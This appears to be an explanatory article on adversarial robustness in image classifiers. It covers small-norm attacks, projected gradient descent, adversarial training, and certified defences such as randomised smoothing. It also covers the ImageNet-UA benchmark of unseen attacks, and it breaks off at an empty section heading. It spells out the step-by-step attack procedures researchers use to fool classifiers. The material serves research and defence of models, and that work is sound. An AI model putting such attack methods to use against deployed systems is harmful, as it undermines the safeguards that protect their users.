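# Testing adversarial robustness against unseen and expensive attacks

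## What is a small-norm attack, and why did testing start there?

Adversarial robustness is the ability of an AI system to keep working when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. Much of the research has dealt with image classifiers, programs that take a picture and return a label such as "panda" or "stop sign". But spammers also want to get their mail past filters, and malware writers want scanners to judge their programs harmless. An *adversarial example* is an input that an attacker has chosen to make a model give a wrong or forbidden output. Many papers use the term more narrowly. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses it only for natural-looking inputs that differ from real ones by a small, carefully made change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) leaves the size of the change out of the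 basic definition and treats it as one restriction that a tester may place on the attacker.

The narrow usage goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term. They took a picture that a network labelled correctly, picked a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change that would make the network give that label while keeping every pixel within its legal range. Finding the exact smallest change is too hard with a neural network, so they used an approximation that trades off the size of the change against the network's error on the chosen label. It succeeded on every image they tried, in every network they studied. In one demonstration, the image classifier AlexNet labelled a set of randomly chosen pictures "ostrich" after an average change of about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255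 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

Random noise is far less harmful than changes chosen to fool the network. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added noise so heavy that a person could hardly read the digits, and a network still got 51% of them right. Changes about a sixteenth as large, found by search, brought accuracy to zero. The attacks also carried over from one network to another, so an attacker might succeed without seeing the target. A second network misclassified 20.3% of the digits altered to fool one small network, but made no errors on digits with somewhat larger random noise.

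### Stating who the attacker is

Researchers can test a claim of robustness only if they know which attacker it concerns. They describe that attacker in a *threat model*, a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge, permitted changes and resources. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a proposed defence is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute, since an attacker with no limits could corrupt the model's stored weights.

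An attacker may want to cause any mistake or one particular mistake. A malware author, for example, gains when a scanner passes a malicious program but not when it flags a harmless one, so a defender may care only about the malicious programs that the scanner misses.

Tests usually assume one of two levels of attacker knowledge. With *white-box access*, the attacker sees the model's weights and gradients (here, how the model's error would respond to a slight change in each part of the input). With *black-box access*, the attacker sees only outputs, sometimes for a limited number of queries. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) also lists intermediate "grey-box" cases and a "no-box" case with no direct access, and explains that white-box testing became the norm because it permits the strongest attacks and so measures robustness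 most accurately. An older reason is Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. A defence that survives a white-box attacker will also survive a black-box one, but the reverse is not guaranteed.

The same 2025 paper includes computational effort among the attacker's capabilities. Most image research has focused instead on defining precisely what the attacker may change.

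### Measuring the size of a change

The *perturbation set* contains every altered version of an input that the attacker is allowed to submit. For images, most researchers have defined it as all pictures within a fixed distance ε of the original.

To measure distance, treat the picture as a list of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, is a list of 3,072 numbers, which can all be scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Subtracting the original list from the altered one gives the change, δ. An lp norm is a way of boiling δ down to a single size, and three of them dominate the literature:

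- The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single number.
- The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary straight-line distance in 3,072 dimensions.
- The L1 norm is the sum of the changes, ignoring their signs.

A *small-norm attack* keeps the chosen norm of the change under a small limit, ε. The most common limit for small colour images is an L∞ norm of 8/255 (about 0.031), which lets the attacker change every number by up to eight brightness steps. If all 3,072 numbers change by the full amount, the L2 norm reaches its maximum of 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74, and the L1 norm reaches its maximum of 8/255 × 3,072, or about 96.

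An attacker with an L2 limit of 1.74 could instead turn a single black pixel white, which moves three numbers from 0 to 1, for an L2 change of √3, or about 1.73. In L2, that change is almost the same size as a faint change across the whole picture, while in L∞ it is 32 times larger. Choosing a norm therefore means choosing which kinds of alteration to worry about.

None of the three norms measures what a person sees. If a checkerboard with black and white alternating at every pixel shifts sideways by one pixel, it looks the same, but every pixel switches between black and white, so each of the 3,072 numbers changes as much as it can. Replacing the checkerboard with a blank grey square destroys the pattern but changes each number only half as much.

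| Change to a 32 by 32 colour image | L∞ | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every number moved by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96.4 |
| One black pixel turned white | 1 | 1.73 | 3 |
| Fine checkerboard turned plain grey | 0.5 | 27.7 | 1,536 |
| Fine checkerboard shifted by one pixel | 1 | 55.4 | 3,072 |

The usual justification for norms is that if ε is small enough, the altered picture almost always shows the same thing as the original, so the correct label has not changed. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a clear version of this argument. An 8-bit image already discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier's answer should not depend on differences that small. This argument supports the L∞ norm in particular, because that norm limits the change to each number in the image separately.

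### How an attack finds the change

Goodfellow and colleagues also explained why such slight changes have such a large effect. A linear model multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. The attacker increases each number by ε if its weight is positive and decreases it by ε if its weight is negative, so every change raises the total. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the total rises by ε × m × n. The L∞ norm of the change stays at ε however many inputs there are, but the effect on the total grows with the number of inputs. For the image above, with ε at 8/255, the total moves as much as if 96 inputs of average weight had each changed from 0 to 1. Neural networks are more complicated, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers build them to behave in largely linear ways because such networks are easier to train.

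The explanation suggested a very cheap attack, the fast gradient sign method. The attacker computes the gradient once and moves every number by ε in whichever direction raises the model's error. On MNIST, with ε at 0.25, one network misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. (A limit of 0.25 is generous, but MNIST digits are nearly pure black and white and people can still read them.)

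One large step is a crude way to search, because the gradient changes as the input moves. *Projected gradient descent*, usually shortened to PGD, takes many small steps instead. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. Their settings for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 colour photographs in ten classes, show how it runs, with pixel values on the scale from 0 to 255 and a limit of 8:

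1. Start from a random point inside the limit, by adding to each number a random amount between −8 and 8.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The loss is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse.
3. Move each number by 2 in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Put back any number that has strayed more than 8 from its original value, setting it to the nearest permitted value. This is the "projection".
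5. Repeat from the second step, 7 times for a quick attack or 20 for a more thorough one.

Each round replaces the current image xₜ with Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L)), where ∇L is the gradient of the loss at xₜ, α is the step size and Π is the projection. The attack increases the loss, but it is called "descent" because climbing a function is the same as descending its negative. A number can go from its original value to the limit in four steps of 2. After that, the projection holds some numbers at the limit while the rest keep moving.

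PGD can get stuck at a local maximum of the loss and miss a higher one elsewhere in the set. Mądry and colleagues checked for this by restarting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The maxima it reached were far apart but had nearly the same loss. The researchers conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would find points with much higher loss than PGD does, though they allowed that isolated higher maxima might exist. Their evidence is good for the networks they examined, but it does not cover attacks that use other information or defences that distort the gradient.

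### Robust accuracy and adversarial training

*Robust accuracy* is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly when an attack replaces each one with the worst input in its perturbation set. Testers can't search the whole set in practice, so they report accuracy against the attacks they ran, and a better attack can only lower that figure.

The CIFAR-10 results in Mądry and colleagues show how much measured robustness depends on the attack. Their defended network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% against twenty steps. These attacks all used the network's weights. When the attacker instead ran seven-step PGD on an independently trained copy and passed the images to the defended network, accuracy was 64.2%. When the copy had received only ordinary training,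 it was 86.0%. A tester who ran only the last attack would have concluded that the network was barely vulnerable, but its worst-case accuracy is at most 45.8%.

That network's defence was *adversarial training*, which means training a model on attacked inputs that are generated afresh as training goes on. Ordinary training adjusts the model's weights, θ, to make the average loss small on a set of images x with correct labels y. Adversarial training adjusts them to make the loss small on the worst permitted version of each image:

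minimise over θ: the average of [ maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here S is the set of permitted changes. The maximisation inside the brackets is the attack, which PGD approximates, and the minimisation outside is the training. For each batch of images, training attacks the current model, then updates the weights so that the model does better on the attacked images. Danskin's theorem shows that, for smooth functions, improving the model at the worst point also improves it on the min-max objective. Neural networks do not strictly meet the theorem's conditions, but the loss under attack still fell steadily in the experiments.

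Training on fresh attacks reduces error under attack far more than training on random noise. In an earlier version of the method, Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mix of ordinary images and one-step attacks, which cut the error rate under that attack on MNIST from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise, because random changes mostly cancel out. But a model can learn to resist one weak attack and no others. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained against the one-step attack at larger limits had no robustness to PGD.

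Training against PGD with seven attack steps per update takes roughly eight forward and backward passes through the network, where ordinary training takes one. It also needs a bigger network, because small ones trained this way assigned every image to the same class. Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for ordinary training.

Unlike patching individual attacks, the formula can protect against attacks that nobody has invented yet. If the loss is small for every change in S, no attack within S will fool the model. This guarantee doesn't cover changes outside S. Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network at a limit of 0.3, where it kept 89.3% accuracy under their strongest attack, but its accuracy dropped sharply at slightly higher limits. They chose S to represent visual similarity and left better measures of similarity to future research.

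### Why the field settled on small changes

The setting is precise enough that other researchers know exactly what they would have to do to refute a claim such as "60% robust accuracy at an L∞ limit of 8/255", and they can compare two defences tested at the same limit in a table. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, look back on work in this setting as a period of clear goals and simple measurements. They point out that some limit was necessary, because replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog is not an interesting attack.

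Testing also takes little computation and can be automated. A twenty-step attack needs twenty forward and backward passes through the network for each image, and nobody has to look at the result. The tester needs a correct label for the attacked image to judge the model's answer, and under a small limit can reuse the original image's label. Goodfellow and colleagues described this as replacing the human labeller with a rule that copies labels from nearby points. The rule fails when the changes are large. An earlier paper had reported 70% accuracy at an L∞ limit of 0.7, using only the one-step attack. Mądry and colleagues replied that anyone allowed to change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every picture into the same grey square, which no classifier could label.

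Researchers had reasons to study tiny changes even where no criminal would use them. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion uses. A million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of catching the fault, but an attacker who searches for it may find it directly. The same researchers also think the gap between people and machines is worth studying in itself, since a change too faint for a person to notice can make a very accurate classifier less accurate than random guessing.

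RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defences, then reinforced the habit by starting with L∞ changes, L2 changes and common image corruptions because researchers had studied those settings most.

Few of these researchers thought small changes were the whole problem. Carlini and colleagues call the setting "highly limited", citing Gilmer and colleagues' 2018 work on realistic attackers, and Rando and colleagues describe it as a necessary but not sufficient condition for robustness. If a real attacker can make every small change and other changes too, a model that fails on small changes will also fail against that attacker, but passing doesn't show that it can resist the other changes. Some real attackers can't make every small change, though. Someone who puts tape on a road sign can alter it a great deal but can't set individual pixels in the camera's image, and someone disguising malware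 has to keep the program working. These limits seem to justify the hedge in Carlini and colleagues' claim that a model without small-norm robustness will "almost certainly" lack robustness to realistic attacks.

Starting with a necessary condition makes sense if researchers can meet it and move on, but they have not met this one. Rando and colleagues wrote in 2025 that even this "toy" problem remained largely unsolved after a decade of work.

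### A call for different tests

Other researchers wanted to widen the tests without waiting for a solution. In a forum post on open problems in AI safety, Dan Hendrycks and a co-author described adversarial robustness as a crowded field that neglected cases where defenders don't know the form of an attack beforehand or attackers have large budgets. They recorded, among other criticisms, that most research used particular kinds of change to images and ignored unforeseen attacks and large distortions. They were interested partly in AI systems that optimise against other AI systems, where nothing would keep the changes small.

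The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, turned the complaint into a competition, with prizes of $50,000 to $100,000 for safety benchmark ideas. Hendrycks was among the judges, and submissions were open until August 2023. Robustness was one of four categories, as it was in SafeBench, a second competition that the Center opened in March 2024 with $250,000 in prizes for finished benchmarks. In the first competition's brief for adversarial robustness, the Center asked for new and ideally unseen attacks instead of small lp changes and attacks with known defences. It suggested distortions people can see, such as rotation or cropping. It was especially interested in defences against expensive or highly motivated attacks, and it invited benchmarks beyond ordinary images and text, including attacks on systems with several redundant sensors or channels of information.

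## Why does robustness to one attack not carry over to others?

The formula for adversarial training has no term for images outside the chosen set, S, so two networks can satisfy it equally well and still behave quite differently just outside S. Some robustness may carry over to other changes, but the training does not require it.

Rotating a photograph by a few degrees hardly alters what a person sees, but it moves edges onto different pixels and so changes many pixel values by far more than 8/255. Adversarial training with an L∞ limit of 8/255 doesn't train a network on changes that large.

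### Rotations and shifts

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, tested networks against an attacker who could rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to about a tenth of its width, which is three pixels for small images. They tried every combination of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, 775 in all, and counted the network as correct on an image only if it classified every version correctly.

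| Images and training | Unaltered | One random rotation and shift | Worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, adversarial (L∞) | 98.7% | 88.0% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial (L∞) | 80.2% | 58.3% | 6.0% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |

Adversarial training against L∞ changes raised worst-case accuracy slightly on CIFAR-10 but cut it from 26.0% to 1.2% on MNIST. Shifting an image can push part of it out of the frame, so Engstrom and colleagues repeated the test with a black border that kept the whole image in view. The accuracy of ordinary networks still fell to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet.

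The usual method of attack, following the gradient of the loss, did not carry over to rotations and shifts either. It left the ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 62.7% accuracy, while trying ten random transformations brought accuracy down to 20.1%. Unlike the loss for pixel changes, the loss for rotations has many low peaks where a gradient search gets stuck. A tester who relied on that search would have overstated this network's accuracy under attack by about 60 percentage points.

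Defenders can fix much of this once they know about it, but the fix is again adversarial training, with rotations and shifts as the new S. Engstrom and colleagues tried ten random transformations of each training image and trained on the worst. They also had the network vote over several transformed copies of each test image. Together these steps raised worst-case accuracy to 98% on MNIST, 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet.

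### When two kinds of robustness conflict

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proved that in some cases no classifier can resist even two kinds of change, so a defender cannot always become robust to every known kind by putting them all into S.

Their proof uses an artificial task. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the classifier receives d + 1 numbers. The first number, x₀, equals y with some high probability and −y otherwise. Each of the other d numbers comes from a bell curve with variance 1 and mean yη, where η = α/√d for some constant α. Suppose α is 2 and d is 10,000, so η is 0.02. Each of these d numbers is almost useless by itself for guessing y, but their sum has a mean of 200 or −200 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches y about 98% of the time.

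One good classifier uses only x₀. An L1 attacker with a total budget of 2 can change x₀ from 1 to −1, but an L∞ attacker who can move each number by at most 2η, or 0.04, can't. Another good classifier adds up the weak numbers. The L1 attacker can move that sum by only 2, but the L∞ attacker can move it by 10,000 × 0.04 = 400, which turns 200 into −200.

A cleverer classifier can't escape by combining the two. Consider an input where x₀ indicates +1 and the weak numbers indicate −1. It may be a +1 example whose weak numbers an L∞ attacker has shifted, or a −1 example whose x₀ an L1 attacker has flipped. Both cases produce exactly the same distribution of inputs, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. Let a be the probability that the classifier returns +1 on such inputs, and b the probability that it returns +1 on the opposite mixture. Then:

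accuracy under the L∞ attack = ½(1 + a − b)

accuracy under the L1 attack = ½(1 + b − a)

A classifier's accuracies against the two attacks add up to at most 100%. If it scores 90% against one, it scores at most 10% against the other, and no classifier has a higher average across the two than one that always answers +1.

Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar result for L∞ changes and rotations. They arranged the numbers in a grid and let the attacker move x₀ to one of N places, where it is hard to distinguish from the weak numbers. When N is 49, α is 2 and there are at least 200 weak numbers, one classifier can keep its error below 10% against L∞ changes and another can do so against rotations, but any single classifier has an average error of at least about 42.5% across the two attacks.

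Real images are far more complicated, and Tramèr and Boneh do not take the theorems as proof that the conflict is unavoidable in practice. They suspect that networks rely on superficial patterns with similar properties. To test for the conflict in real networks, they trained CIFAR-10 networks against L∞ changes of up to 4/255, L1 changes of up to 2,000/255 (about 7.8), and the rotations and shifts from Engstrom and colleagues. When training a network against two attacks, they ran both on every training image and used whichever gave the higher loss.

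| Attacks used in training | Unaltered | L∞ | L1 | Rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.9% |
| L∞ | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 8.9% |
| L1 | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | not reported |
| Rotation and shift | 94.9% | 0.0% | not reported | 82.5% |
| L∞ and L1 | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | not reported |
| L∞ and rotation | 93.1% | 69.6% | not reported | 75.2% |

The conflict is much milder here than in the theorem. Training against L1 gave substantial robustness to L∞, though training against L∞ gave little robustness to L1. When the attacker could choose the worse of L∞ and L1 for each image, the network trained on both kept 61.1% accuracy. Without any conflict it could have reached 66.2%, the accuracy under L1 attack of the network trained only on L1.

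Networks trained on two types of attack were also vulnerable to a mix of them. Tramèr and Boneh let the attacker split its perturbation budget between a rotation and an L∞ change. This lowered the accuracy of the network trained on both from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10, and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Mixing L∞ with L1 lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%. The smaller drop is consistent with their proof that, for a linear classifier, an attacker who mixes two Lp attacks does no better than one who chooses between them.

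On MNIST, the network trained at an L∞ limit of 0.3 had narrow robustness because it had learned filters that ignore any pixel value below 0.3. Most pixels in these digits are black, with a value of 0, so the L∞ attacker could not raise them enough to activate the filters. An L1 attacker with a budget of 10 can turn ten black pixels white, which puts them well above the threshold. Against that attacker the network's accuracy was 12.1%, no better than the 12.4% of an ordinary network. Separate networks reached 91.1% against L∞, 78.5% against L1 and 71.8% against L2, but the best single network reached only 52.4% accuracy when the attacker could choose among the three. It had also learned thresholds, which left the L1 and L2 attacks used in its training with no gradient to follow.

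*Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) reports that training networks against elastic deformations, which stretch and bend an image, gave them little robustness to some other attacks and sometimes made them more vulnerable to those attacks.

L1 and L∞ attacks look less like opposites in recent work than in the artificial task, where the L1 attacker succeeds by using the whole budget on one number. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) ran L1 attacks with an added cap on how far any single number could move. Across 18 combinations of attack, undefended network and dataset, caps of 32/255 or less preserved a median of 97% of the attacks' success. In 11 of the 18, a cap of 8/255 or less preserved at least 95%. Many L1 attacks on undefended networks could therefore also have stayed within a commonly used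 L∞ limit. Results for adversarially trained networks varied more. Because the conflict between L1 and L∞ robustness concerns defended networks, these findings cast more doubt on the simple explanation for it than on Tramèr and Boneh's measurements.

### What a certificate covers

A *certified defence* does not depend on which attacks the researchers happened to run. It comes with a proof that no change within a stated set can alter the model's answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave a tight guarantee for a method that works even on ImageNet. *Randomised smoothing* wraps an ordinary classifier in three steps:

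1. Make many copies of the image and add fresh Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to every number in each copy.
2. Run the classifier on each copy.
3. Return the most common label.

Moving the original image a short distance moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same distance. The old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the winning label can lose only a limited share of the vote. If that label wins a share p of the copies, and p is more than half, no change with an L2 norm below R can unseat it, where

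R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ at 0.5 and p at 84%, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1 and R is about 0.5. The defender has to estimate p from a finite number of copies, so the guarantee is itself probabilistic, as *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes.

Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet against every L2 change smaller than 0.5. This was a real advance, but it covers only a small set of changes. Turning one black pixel white is an L2 change of 1.73, more than three times the limit. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, an attacker who spreads the change evenly can shift each color value by only a third of one brightness step. Slightly rotating a detailed photograph changes it by far more than the limit, so the certificate does not cover rotations like this.

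The kind of noise determines the shape of the certified set. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) explains that Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction certifies only an L2 ball, and that researchers have used other distributions to certify other shapes. Each new proof still gives no guarantee outside the region it certifies.

### Ignoring changes that matter

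Even inside that region, a certificate proves only that the model's answer stays the same, which is desirable only if the correct answer does too.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann et al., 2020) distinguishes two kinds of failure. A *sensitivity* failure occurs when the model changes its answer even though the picture still shows the same thing, and an *invariance* failure occurs when the model keeps its answer even though the picture now shows something else. In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but an overly robust model still returns 3.

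The argument is that the size of a change, measured by a norm, doesn't match how people perceive it. For a given image, let ε* be the size of the smallest change that gives it a different correct label. Some larger changes, such as a shift of the whole picture, leave the label the same. If a defender trains only for changes no larger than ε*, the model may still fail on the shift. If the defender raises the limit above ε* to cover the shift, training also teaches the model to ignore the change that altered the label, so no limit avoids both failures.

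A better measure of distance would solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding a perfect one is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Given a measure that always put images with the same label closer together than images with different labels, you could classify a new image by copying the label of its nearest neighbour.

They then tested a network certified to be 87% accurate on MNIST under L∞ changes of up to 0.4. An automated search altered 100 digits within that limit to resemble digits of another class, one researcher altered 50 by hand, and 40 people labelled the results. The network returned the original label for 96% of the automated examples, which was consistent with its certificate, but it agreed with the people on only 63% of them and on 12% of the handmade ones. The proof was mathematically sound, but it assumed that the altered digits kept their original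 labels, and people often labelled them differently.

Tramèr and colleagues found that more robust networks agreed with people less often on the automated examples that had changed people's answers. At a limit of 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people on 33% of these examples, and a network adversarially trained at that limit agreed on none. The sample was small, because the search had succeeded on only 21 of 100 digits. But across a series of networks trained at limits from 0 to 0.4, agreement with people also fell as the limit rose.

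Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, because MNIST contains only tidy, centred digits. For instance, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that an MNIST digit is an 8, and it survives L∞ changes of 0.4, but it would presumably be a poor clue in handwriting generally.

Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image task on which researchers had achieved robustness to large changes. They suggest that some CIFAR-10 defences against changes of 32/255 may already be too invariant, since changes of that size can make one class of object resemble another. At the usual 8/255, their results suggest a risk for future defences more than they demonstrate a fault in current ones.

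### When robustness does carry over

In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) asked under what conditions robustness would extend to an unseen attack. They call the set of changes used in training the source, S, and the set the attacker really uses the target, T, and assume that T contains all of S and more. L_S and L_T are the model's average losses under the worst change in each set. They split the network into a feature extractor, h, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a final classifier, g, which turns that list into an answer.

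The key quantity is *variation*. For each image, take the two altered versions in T whose features lie furthest apart, and measure the L2 distance between those features. The average over all images is V(h, T). The theorem states that

L_T − L_S ≤ ρ × k × V(h, T)

It assumes that g and the loss function are both *Lipschitz*, which means their outputs can't change by more than a fixed multiple of the change in their inputs. The multiple is k for g and ρ for the loss. The result follows because the worst loss in T exceeds the worst loss in S by at most the largest gap between the losses at any two points in T. Points with similar features must have similar losses, so the distance between features limits that gap.

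A tighter version matches each image in T to the image in S with the closest features, and replaces V with the largest feature distance between any matched pair. An unseen attack can do great harm only if it produces features far from any that the training attack could produce.

A defender who doesn't know T can't use either version. Dai and colleagues therefore assume that some increasing function s, with s(0) = 0, satisfies V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S)) for every feature extractor h the model could learn. If s exists, a defender can lower the bound by reducing variation over the known set S. They also built this idea into a training method. They proved that s exists for linear feature extractors and lp attacks, provided that the extractor doesn't stretch some directions far more than others. It doesn't exist when S contains only the unaltered image, because variation over S is then zero whatever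 the variation over T. Whether it exists for neural networks is unknown. In 315 saved networks for each training attack, a straight line was enough to bound V(h, T) in terms of V(h, S), but other networks might break the pattern.

The bound can also be too loose to be useful. For a CIFAR-10 network trained at 8/255, the fitted line predicted a loss of up to 12.85 at 16/255, but the measured loss was 2.44. Guessing evenly among ten classes gives a loss of about 2.30. In another case the measured loss was 1.51, above the estimate of 1.16, so a line fitted to past networks does not guarantee an upper bound.

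Robustness to one attack carried over unevenly to others in one set of measurements. A CIFAR-10 network trained at an L∞ limit of 8/255 kept 47.5% accuracy against that attack, and adding a recolouring attack did not lower the figure. Raising the attack's limit to 12/255 reduced accuracy to 28.1%. Adding an attack that slightly warps the image reduced it to 4.4%, and letting the attacker choose among all the attacks tested reduced it to 2.5%.

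In a wider comparison, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023, *MultiRobustBench*) tested 16 defended networks, including some designed to resist several attacks, against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. Every network did worse than random guessing against its worst attack. Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024, *Position*) report that the best network scored 3.3%, and they think it unlikely that any single model will achieve reasonable robustness to all present and future attacks.

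## How can a benchmark use attacks the defender has not seen?

No test can cover every possible attack, so researchers can hold some back, forbid defenders to train on them, and use the results to estimate how well a model would withstand other unseen attacks. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) introduces one such benchmark, ImageNet-UA. It uses photographs from ImageNet, a large collection whose standard version has 1,000 classes. A later, much larger version of the paper covers models released in 2023.

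Kaufmann and colleagues define the unseen robustness of a classifier f as:

average over (x, y) and A of [ minimum over x′ in S_A(x) of 1{f(x′) = y} ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, and A is an attack drawn at random from some population of attacks. S_A(x) is the perturbation set for that attack, and 1{f(x′) = y} equals 1 if the classifier labels x′ correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The minimum is 1 only if the classifier labels every permitted version of the image correctly. Ordinary robust accuracy has the same form with a single fixed attack. In the new definition, the attack is random, but the attacker still searches for the most damaging version of it. If the attack is snow, for example, the attacker searches for the most damaging snowfall.

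### Attacks with hidden variables

To apply the definition, Kaufmann and colleagues needed many different attacks that ran quickly. They wrote nineteen, eighteen of them new, all in the same form. Each is a function A(x, δ) that takes an image x and a list of hidden variables δ and returns an altered image. In the Snow attack, the hidden variables set the brightness of individual snowflakes. In the Elastic attack, they set how far and in which direction each part of the image moves. The attacker must keep the L∞ or L2 norm of δ below a limit, ε.

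The attacker searches for the most damaging δ by running projected gradient descent on the hidden variables instead of the pixels. The main ImageNet attacks run for 80 to 100 steps.

A small change in δ can alter many pixels by a large amount, so these attacks can produce images far outside the usual limit of 8/255. They also rely heavily on the gradient. In one comparison, trying 1,000 random settings for each image left accuracy at 74.1%, while the gradient search cut it to 7.2%. Engstrom and colleagues found the opposite for rotations, where random trials worked better than the gradient.

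Eight "core" attacks determine the benchmark score. Kaufmann and colleagues chose them for their variety and because they worked on both small and large models.

| Core attack | What it does to the picture | People who still chose the right label |
|---|---|---|
| Wood | Lays rings like wood grain over it | 91.4% |
| Glitch | Greys it, cuts it into horizontal bars and shifts the colours in each | 80.2% |
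| JPEG | Alters the compressed form of the image, then decompresses it | 93.4% |
| Gabor | Covers parts of it with patterned noise | 93.4% |
| Kaleidoscope | Overlays coloured polygons | 93.0% |
| Pixel | Makes it blocky, by a different amount in each block | 92.6% |
| Snow | Adds snowflakes | 90.0% |
| Elastic | Warps it | 92.0% |

The other eleven attacks include fog, motion blur, polka dots, whirlpools and grey "prison bars". Defenders may use these to tune their methods, and researchers can also run them for a fuller evaluation.

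Every attack has a low, a medium and a high distortion level. For JPEG, the limits on the hidden variables are 1/255, 3/255 and 6/255, and for Snow they are L2 norms of 10, 15 and 25. These limits are in different units and aren't directly comparable, so the designers had to decide how much snow counts as "medium". The main results all use the medium level.

The last column of the table comes from a study that checked whether the attacks had changed what the images showed. Four people labelled each medium-level image, and the majority answer counted. They labelled about 91% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 95.4% of unaltered ones. The main problem was Glitch, where people judged 16% of the images corrupted or ambiguous, so even an excellent classifier could not be expected to score close to 100% on it. The comparison with machines also slightly favours people, who chose from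 a set of labels after being told that one of them was right. The study did not cover the eleven extra attacks, one of which blends in a picture of a different class and so might well change the correct answer.

Defenders must not use any of the test attacks to build the defence. They must also let the attacker compute gradients through the whole defence, and the attacker has white-box access throughout.

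### From UAR to UA2

In the first version of the paper, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) scored models differently. Their *Unforeseen Attack Robustness*, or UAR, compares a model with a specialist that has trained on the attack in question:

UAR(A) = 100 × (sum of the model's accuracies at six distortion sizes) / (sum of the best accuracies that adversarial training against A achieves at those sizes)

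If a model's six accuracies add up to 150 points and the specialists' add up to 300, the UAR is 50. A score near 100 means the model does about as well as a defence with prior knowledge of the attack, as OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019) explains. The final score, mUAR, is the average UAR over six attacks: L1, Elastic, JPEG, Fog, Snow and Gabor.

Kang and colleagues used this score to show that testing only against the training attack can be misleading. When they raised the L∞ limit used in training from 4 to 16 brightness steps on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, UAR against L∞ attacks rose from 72.1 to 89.1, but mUAR fell from 42.3 to 37.5.

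The benchmark uses six distortion sizes because testing only a narrow range can reverse the conclusion. For example, one network trained against L2 changes seemed to resist small elastic distortions but failed against larger ones.

In the current version, Kaufmann and colleagues replaced UAR with *Unforeseen Adversarial Accuracy*, or UA2, which is simply the average accuracy against the eight core attacks:

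UA2 = (1/8) × [Acc(JPEG) + Acc(Elastic) + Acc(Wood) + Acc(Glitch) + Acc(Kaleidoscope) + Acc(Pixel) + Acc(Snow) + Acc(Gabor)]

For DINOv2, a large vision model pretrained on images without labels, adding the eight accuracies from lowest to highest gives

(14.2 + 14.3 + 17.2 + 17.7 + 29.9 + 39.7 + 42.6 + 46.2) / 8 = 27.7%

UA2 is easier to compute because nobody has to train specialist networks first. However, a score of 14.2% against Snow does not show what a defence trained on Snow would achieve. UA2 also covers only one distortion level at a time, which brings back some of the risk that the six sizes were meant to remove.

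### Average and worst-case scores

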